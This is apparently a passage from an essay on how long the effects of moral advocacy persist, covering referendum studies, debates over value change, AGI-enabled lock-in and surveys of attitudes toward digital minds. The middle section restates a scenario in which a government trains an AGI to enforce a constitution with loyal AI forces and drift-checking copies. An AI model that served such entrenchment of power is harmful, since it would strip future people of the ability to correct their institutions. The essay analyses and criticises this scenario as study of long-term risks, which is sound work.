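In these figures, more of the effect disappeared because the change would have come anyway than because opponents undid it. Right after the vote, the difference between the two groups was presumably close to 100 points. Repeal and similar reversals removed a little over 20 of those points, and later adoption of the policies that had failed removed almost 40.

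The loss also slowed with time. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years. If the loss had continued at a constant rate, 25 per cent of the effect would have remained after a century, instead of about 40 per cent. Most failed proposals that eventually passed did so within the first few decades. Organisations that estimate the benefits of policy campaigns have typically assumed that a victory brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks a victory probably adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time a policy is in force.

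The study measures policies, not attitudes. The policies most likely lasted because the public and politicians stopped paying attention to the subject, so nobody reopened the question. Freitas-Groff found no sign that people came to like a policy because it had passed, and policies likely to get more attention after the vote were somewhat less persistent. This makes the study a doubtful guide to moral change, because moral campaigners usually want people to keep caring about their subject. That may help the attitude last, but it also keeps the law open to challenge.

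The 100-year estimate also comes only from votes in the early twentieth century. Where legislators can weaken a proposal, as in Congress, failed bills often pass later in a milder form, so a victory there may change less than the referendum figures suggest. Freitas-Groff guesses that culture is less persistent than policy.

### Doubts about wanting to change future values

In *Against moral advocacy*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) makes a different objection. He calls shaping long-term values far-fetched, but mainly argues that it would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

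In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Tobias Baumann interprets Christiano as saying that spreading values is often a zero-sum game. If one group promotes its values, others promote opposing ones, and the efforts cancel. If two groups each spend a million dollars and opinion doesn't change, both would have been better off agreeing not to campaign. American attitudes to abortion have barely changed, which could be because the two sides' efforts cancelled or because neither side persuaded anyone.

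Baumann replies that values are rarely exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimize total welfare, for example, and someone who does not care about animals loses little when others start caring about them. He also thinks Christiano's objection applies only to advocacy that just promotes a conclusion, because advocacy that gives people arguments to think about benefits people of all views.

Another worry is that reflection will settle what people value regardless of today's campaigns. Future people may have far more time and better tools for thinking about ethics. If careful thought leads everyone to the same conclusions, a campaign can affect only the years before people reach them, not the distant future. Those years might still matter a great deal to anyone who suffers during them.

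The argument assumes that the values people start with do not influence the conclusions they reach. Baumann points out that even after reflecting, people often end up with the values they met first, or with those of someone they respect. MacAskill adds that some values are self-protecting. For example, a person who wants to obey a religious teacher, and wants to go on wanting this, has a reason to avoid any reflection that might weaken the wish. But neither can rule out that most people would agree after enough thought, since nobody has observed a whole society reflecting in this way.

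A related view is that technology and economic change determine values, so advocates only voice changes that would have happened anyway. Baumann thinks values also affect technology, and gives the example of concern for animals speeding up the development of meat grown from cells. The history of women's rights offers mixed support for the view that material change determines values, since material progress explains the acceptance of working wives better than it explains suffrage.

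### Influence that outlasts the values

A campaign can affect the distant future even if the values it spreads later fade. Baumann notes that people it wins over may, in the coming decades, take part in decisions with lasting results, such as how to design AI. A small minority might be enough to influence such decisions. Most people care little about farm animals, yet many countries have basic welfare laws and require slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them.

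Baumann also questions whether the effect must shrink. New supporters can recruit others, so the difference a campaign makes might grow, as a minority view can in Bisin and Verdier's model.

Two of Baumann's other replies are weaker. He expects little backlash against compassionate ideas because no movement exists to oppose them. But anti-vivisectionists had campaigned for decades before the Research Defence Society formed to oppose them, so opponents of today's campaigns may not have organised yet. He also cites democracy, feminism and anti-racism as evidence that values do not always return to an old equilibrium. They are good evidence for that, but little evidence on whether the same changes would have come anyway. Baumann ends up only "mildly optimistic" about advocacy and unsure whether it does more good than work on new technologies.

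Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, are more confident. They want advocates to prioritize widening the moral circle, ideally to all sentient beings. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society values for their own sake. They argue that greater concern for some excluded groups makes people more concerned about other excluded groups. If so, part of a campaign's effect could survive in causes its founders never considered. But this spread can be slow, as the long gap between abolition and equal voting rights shows.

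*How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?* (Harris, 2019) reviews how far a small group can steer such changes. Harris concludes that small groups of thoughtful people can influence history significantly, but that luck and slow trends limit them. Different chance events in the summer of 1914 might plausibly have prevented the First World War. Some kind of upheaval in France was likely in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, though the Revolution's course was not fixed. The industrial revolution probably depended little on chance.

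History's dependence on chance does not necessarily help campaigners. If small events can redirect history, a campaign may have huge effects that nobody could have predicted, and these are as likely to be bad as good. The expected effect can therefore wash out even while the actual consequences grow. Harris's argument requires that people can change the course of history and can predict the results well enough to steer it. He was working for the Sentience Institute, which promotes moral circle expansion, and he relied mainly on summaries of the historical research. His review is better evidence that small groups can change events than that their effects last.

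MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* has a framework that keeps these questions apart. It multiplies three quantities:

- significance, the average value that a change adds in each year it lasts
- persistence, the number of years it lasts
- contingency, the share of those years in which the world would otherwise have lacked it.

Suppose a reform does 10 units of good a year and lasts 200 years, but would have come 50 years later without the campaign. Its contingency is 50 ÷ 200, or 25 per cent, so the campaign was worth 10 × 200 × 0.25 = 500 units. If the reform would never have come without the campaign, the campaign was worth 2,000 units. MacAskill thinks abolition may have been a reform that would never have come without campaigning.

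Making a reform last longer does not increase the campaign's value if the reform was coming anyway. If the reform lasts 400 years, its contingency drops to 12.5 per cent and the campaign is still worth 500. A campaign has a very long effect only if the new values last and the old ones would have lasted without it.

### Could values stop changing?

MacAskill accepts that values have been in constant flux, but he thinks they could settle, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it comes to rest in one slot. He argues that technology could soon bring lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society is locked in once people's uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. It may still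 change after that, but within a much narrower range.

Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. As MacAskill restates it, a dominant government could write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and have the goal of enforcing it. The government would put the AGI in charge of a police force and army made up of loyal AI systems and robots. It would also store copies of the original AGI in several places and use them to check whether later versions had drifted from the original goals. Founders of earlier states had no enforcer that would never die or reinterpret their wishes.

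MacAskill describes other routes to the same result. Rulers might live indefinitely, or copy their minds into computers. People might fix their own beliefs so that no evidence could change them. Parents and AI developers might choose the values of the beings they create, which would end cohort replacement as a source of moral change. Shocks would also be rarer if inventors had almost nothing left to discover, or if one power had no rivals.

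Lock-in can happen in stages. Rulers who are secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Their chance of keeping power depends on how quickly the risk of losing it falls from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, they have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and the chance keeps falling towards zero after that. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

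He is not certain that any of this will happen. He estimates that about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be will be settled this century, mostly by events other than human extinction or AI taking control.

History only partly supports MacAskill's case. He lists rulers who tried to eliminate rival beliefs, including Mary I of England, Hitler and Pol Pot, which is good evidence that people in power will try to entrench their values. But Mary's successor reversed her religious policy within a few years, and the regimes of Hitler and Pol Pot also fell quickly. His clearest example of a successful attempt is the crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. His case therefore relies on technology removing the causes of past failures, and no earlier example can confirm that it would.

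The plan for an enforced constitution also assumes that developers can reliably give an AGI a goal and later check that the AGI still has it. Rival powers might keep any one government from becoming dominant, although MacAskill thinks they could bind each other with treaties that AI systems enforce. He also concedes that a dictator might give up power or have a change of heart.

Even if lock-in does occur, it would preserve whatever values powerful people held at the time, so a campaign's effect would have to last until then. At a loss of 2 per cent a year, 67 per cent of the effect would remain if lock-in came in 20 years, but only 13 per cent if it came in 100. Lock-in would also preserve the values of a campaign's opponents if they held power. Harris suggests that advocates might find it easier to persuade the few people who control an important technology than a whole society, but their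 opponents might find it easier too.

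## Attitudes toward digital minds

Digital minds are hypothetical computer systems with experiences or interests that could matter morally. Efforts to shape attitudes toward them today will benefit them only if the effects last until they exist, which could be in a few years, near the end of the century or never.

### When digital minds might exist

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists in February and March 2025. It asked about computer systems capable of subjective experience, counting only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults similar questions in May 2024, but set no minimum capacity for welfare. The table gives the median answers.

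| Chance that such systems exist (%) | Caviola and Saad's experts | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the year of the survey | 4.5 | 1 | 5 |
| By 2030 | 20 | not asked | not asked |
| By 2034 | not asked | 25 | 30 |
| By 2040 | 40 | not asked | not asked |
| By 2050 | 50 | not asked | not asked |
| By 2100 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| Never | 27 | 10 | 25 |

Caviola and Saad's median participant saw a 73 per cent chance that someone will eventually create a digital mind. This implies a 27 per cent chance of "never", though the survey did not ask about that directly. Only eight of 66 participants put the chance of creation below half. Among AI researchers, the mean chance of "never" was 29 per cent, far above the median of 10, so some must have given very high figures.

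The experts' estimates also varied by field. The median chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50 per cent among both digital-minds researchers and AI specialists, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters, though only seven forecasters took part. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. But many participants lowered their estimates for later years because a catastrophe might stop anyone from creating digital minds, so the chances are higher than the table suggests if civilisation survives.

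Nobody seems to have repeated the survey in 2026, but a related one has appeared. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers surveyed experts, mainly about consciousness in infants, and asked which groups have some conscious members. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 6 per cent chose current AI systems and 39 per cent chose future ones. The survey had no "don't know" option, so the other 61 per cent did not necessarily think AI will never be conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combined evidence from many theories of consciousness and found that the evidence weighed against 2024 language models being conscious.

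These forecasts concern whether AI will feel anything, whereas forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) concern what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Caviola and Saad's experts also gave digital minds an even chance by 2050, but the two surveys asked different people about different things. Caviola and Saad's median participant saw only a 27.5 per cent chance that digital minds would come before AGI. Some may have expected AGI to help create digital minds, while others may have felt surer that AGI was close.

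### Five, twenty and sixty years

Suppose a campaign in 2026 raises the share of American adults who feel concern for digital minds by 10 percentage points. The effect that remains when it is needed will depend on how many of those adults are still alive, whether they keep their new view, and whether younger people adopt it.

| | 2031 | 2046 | 2086 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that digital minds exist by then (%) | 22 | 46 | 61 |
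| Share of adults who were already adults in 2026 (%) | 91 | 66 | under 10 |
| Points left if adults keep the view and new adults never adopt it | 9.1 | 6.6 | under 1 |
| Points left if adults keep half the gain and new adults adopt all of it | 5.4 | 6.7 | over 9 |

The chances of digital minds are linear interpolations between Caviola and Saad's medians. The population shares are estimates based on the census age groups in Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, with a constant age mix and no migration.

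If digital minds arrive within five years, nearly everyone who will decide how to treat them is already an adult, so it matters most whether adults keep their views. Kiley and Vaisey's panel data suggest that adults rarely change their moral views permanently. But the panels covered subjects such as race and family, which most people had known about since childhood, and views on digital minds may be less stable. Support for same-sex marriage among Republicans fell by 18 points in four years, so even opinions on a familiar subject can change substantially in that time.

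In 2046 about a third of adults will be people who are children now or not yet born. None of them will be older than 37, so people who are already adults will probably still hold most senior posts in government and business. A 25-year-old persuaded today would be 45. Young adults therefore matter out of proportion to their numbers over this period, particularly if they choose careers in AI or public policy.

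By 2086 almost all of today's adults will have died or be at least 78, so the effect will depend on how much of it each generation passes to the next. Sixty years is about 2.4 generations. If each generation keeps half of the previous generation's effect, 19 per cent of the original will remain, but if each keeps 90 per cent, 78 per cent will. Courses, laws and organisations that outlast their founders could increase the share that each generation keeps.

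Attitudes toward digital minds may not need to last much longer than the wait for the first ones. Caviola and Saad asked participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its creation. If their numbers grow that fast, people may have to make the main decisions about them quickly, and those decisions could have lasting effects, especially if lock-in follows.

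### Public concern before and after ChatGPT

The longest record of public concern for AI is the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2024) report 3,500 responses from three waves: one in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and two in 2023. The latest wave with published results, from November and December 2024, included 1,099 adults. All samples were designed to represent the American population.

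Respondents rate on a 0-to-100 slider how much current AI systems have mental capacities such as feelings and rational thought. They also say how much moral concern they should show for particular kinds of AI, and whether they agree with various statements. The reported agreement levels include people who only "somewhat agree" and exclude those with no opinion.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
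| Mental capacities of current AI (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 48.6 | 45.6 |
| Moral concern for AI (1 to 5) | not available | 2.95 | 2.94 |
| Support for a ban on developing sentient AI (%) | 58 | 62 | 66 |

Moral concern for particular kinds of AI rose between 2021 and 2023, as did ratings of AI's mental capacities. Agreement with general moral statements did not rise, nor did the share of people who thought some AI systems were already sentient. By 2024 the rise in mental capacity ratings seems to have disappeared, while moral concern was level with 2023. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the earlier scores are averages of separate questions, while the 2024 scores are unweighted and may not cover exactly the same questions.

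Support for a ban rose in each wave, according to Pauketat and colleagues' 2026 report. But Anthis and colleagues put support at 69 per cent in 2023, which would mean it fell slightly in 2024. Support for a ban is also a poor measure of moral concern, because people may want a ban to protect themselves. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59 per cent of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

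The Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*), but it does not seem to have published the results. The published series therefore ends before many people had used the more capable systems of 2025 and 2026.

The 2024 survey offers some evidence on familiarity because it also included 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. In that group, 64 per cent had talked with an AI system, compared with 29 per cent of the representative sample.

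| Beliefs about sentient AI, 2024 (%) | Representative sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 17 | 11 |
| It does not exist yet | 45 | 64 |
| Not sure whether it exists | 38 | 25 |
| It is possible | 35 | 41 |

The volunteers had firmer opinions, were more sceptical of existing AI, and had lower average moral concern (2.51). These differences between the samples are weak evidence that using AI makes people more doubtful about it. The volunteers were also more educated, more liberal and less religious, and greater exposure to AI was associated with more moral concern after the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

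Survey answers strongly suggest that many people have no settled opinion on digital minds. In late 2024, 66 per cent of AIMS respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI. A few months earlier, only 31 per cent of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey agreed with a government ban, while 41 per cent disagreed. AIMS respondents expected sentient AI within about five years, but the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave 2050 as the year by which it was as likely as not to exist. Answers that vary so much with the wording resemble the early polls on IVF more than the settled opinions in Kiley and Vaisey's panels.

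Digital minds are also not a priority for many people. A Clearer Thinking study of 403 Americans, reported in the *Digital Minds Newsletter* in June 2026, compared 16 concerns about AI. The suffering of AI systems came last by a wide margin. Spirituality and religiosity were the only personal characteristics associated with greater concern about it, so opinion had not clearly divided along party lines, though a sample this small could miss a modest division. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, support for protecting the welfare of AI with subjective experience was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

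### Laboratories, researchers and lawmakers

Organisations can preserve a value while few people hold it, as the anti-vivisection societies did. By mid-2026 several organisations were working on AI welfare. Eleos AI assesses AI systems and advises developers. New York University and the University of Cambridge have research centres on the subject, and Cambridge started an online course in May 2026. Longview Philanthropy funds fellowships, including some for people who want to move into the field from other careers.

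Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic has done the most on model welfare. It began a research programme on the subject in 2025 and now publishes welfare assessments of its new models. It brought in Eleos and a clinical psychiatrist as outside reviewers for Claude Mythos, and it says it cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4.8 matters morally. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the models seem to have learned how to answer welfare questions, so the assessments may reflect training more than well-being.

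These programmes could be less durable than they look. A company can close a research team far more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, and much of the outside research depends on a few donors. But the assessments create records and methods that other researchers can use, and people trained in one organisation can move to another.

Some US states are writing opposition to AI personhood into law, which would carry that view forward to later generations. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that stop courts and agencies from recognising AI systems as legal persons, and Tennessee has excluded AI from its definition of a person. A similar bill passed the Missouri Senate in May 2026, but the state House blocked it after industry objected. The legal scholar Matthew Liebman sees the Idaho and Utah laws, which also cover animals and nature, as a backlash against attempts to widen the moral circle.

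A state that bans AI personhood can still protect AI systems, just as cruelty to animals is a crime even though animals are not legal persons. But Freitas-Groff's study of referendums suggests that a law can last for decades once people stop paying attention to it. A ban on AI personhood might therefore still be in force in 2046, even if most voters by then believed that some AI systems were conscious.

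Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* also states that AI systems do not have experiences or feel joy or pain. The Catholic Church can teach this to each new generation through its schools and parishes, and no AI welfare group has a comparable network. Many Catholics might still make up their own minds, as many have about the Church's teaching against IVF.

Lucius Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts on how to govern digital minds. Most preferred to build institutions quietly, because the public might dismiss open campaigning as AI hype. They also thought it too early for legislation, since the science is unsettled and a mistaken law could be hard to reverse. This caution may avoid provoking organised opponents, but it leaves lawmaking to less hesitant people, as happened with the state bans.

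### First impressions and real systems

Early advocates would face few firm opinions. In 2024, 40 per cent of Americans were unsure whether sentient AI is possible. The field is also small, so people who enter it now could hold a large share of the important posts in twenty years. The researcher Oscar Delaney argues against leaving the whole subject to a future superintelligence, because even if it could answer every question about AI welfare, the values people start with might influence whether anyone acts on the answers.

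Training specialists is probably a better way to influence events in 2046 than trying to change public opinion today. Specialists use their training throughout their careers, while most people have little reason to think about digital minds until they encounter one. By 2086, today's specialists will have retired, and their influence will depend on whether they leave institutions that train others.

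However, people may learn to care about the wrong systems. Much of today's public discussion is about chatbots and companions that talk like people. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey expected only 10 per cent of digital minds to be designed for social interaction with humans, though about a third of participants expected most digital minds to be. People who have grown fond of a chatbot might go on caring about it even if it has no feelings, and might not care about a conscious system that analyses data and never speaks to them.

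Arguments about imagined minds may transfer badly for another reason. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. Someone persuaded that an exact copy of a human brain would deserve moral concern could still deny that a language model does.

Economic interests may also override early concern. Caviola and Saad's participants expected companies to create most of the first digital minds, and those companies would bear the costs of any protection. The public would also lose something if protection made useful services slower or more expensive. Such protection would be more like vegetarianism, which requires people to give up something every day, than like the early laws against beating horses. Participants expected moderate public support for basic protection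 from harm within a decade of the first digital mind, but only limited support for full civil rights.

Businesses do not all have the same interests, though. Industry helped defeat Missouri's ban on AI personhood, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed giving legal personhood to companies run by AI agents. Neither is a sign of concern for AI welfare, since legal personhood could let an AI system own property and sign contracts without protecting it from suffering.

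Unlike the makers of earlier technologies, AI developers can also influence attitudes by training a system to talk about its own moral status. MacAskill argues that companies have strong economic reasons to train their models to deny being conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants laws requiring AI systems to make clear that they are not sentient, because he thinks an illusion of consciousness would let them manipulate people. If children learn about AI partly by asking it questions, developers' choices will affect which attitudes the next generation picks up, much as schools and broadcasters do, and could outweigh what parents or campaigners teach.

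Direct experience may change people's minds without giving them better evidence. After three days of conversation with Claude, the biologist Richard Dawkins declared that it was conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought he was very likely wrong, and the philosopher David Chalmers argues that no available test can settle whether an AI system is conscious. The birth of healthy babies was evidence against many of the early fears about IVF, but nobody has yet found comparable evidence that would settle this question.
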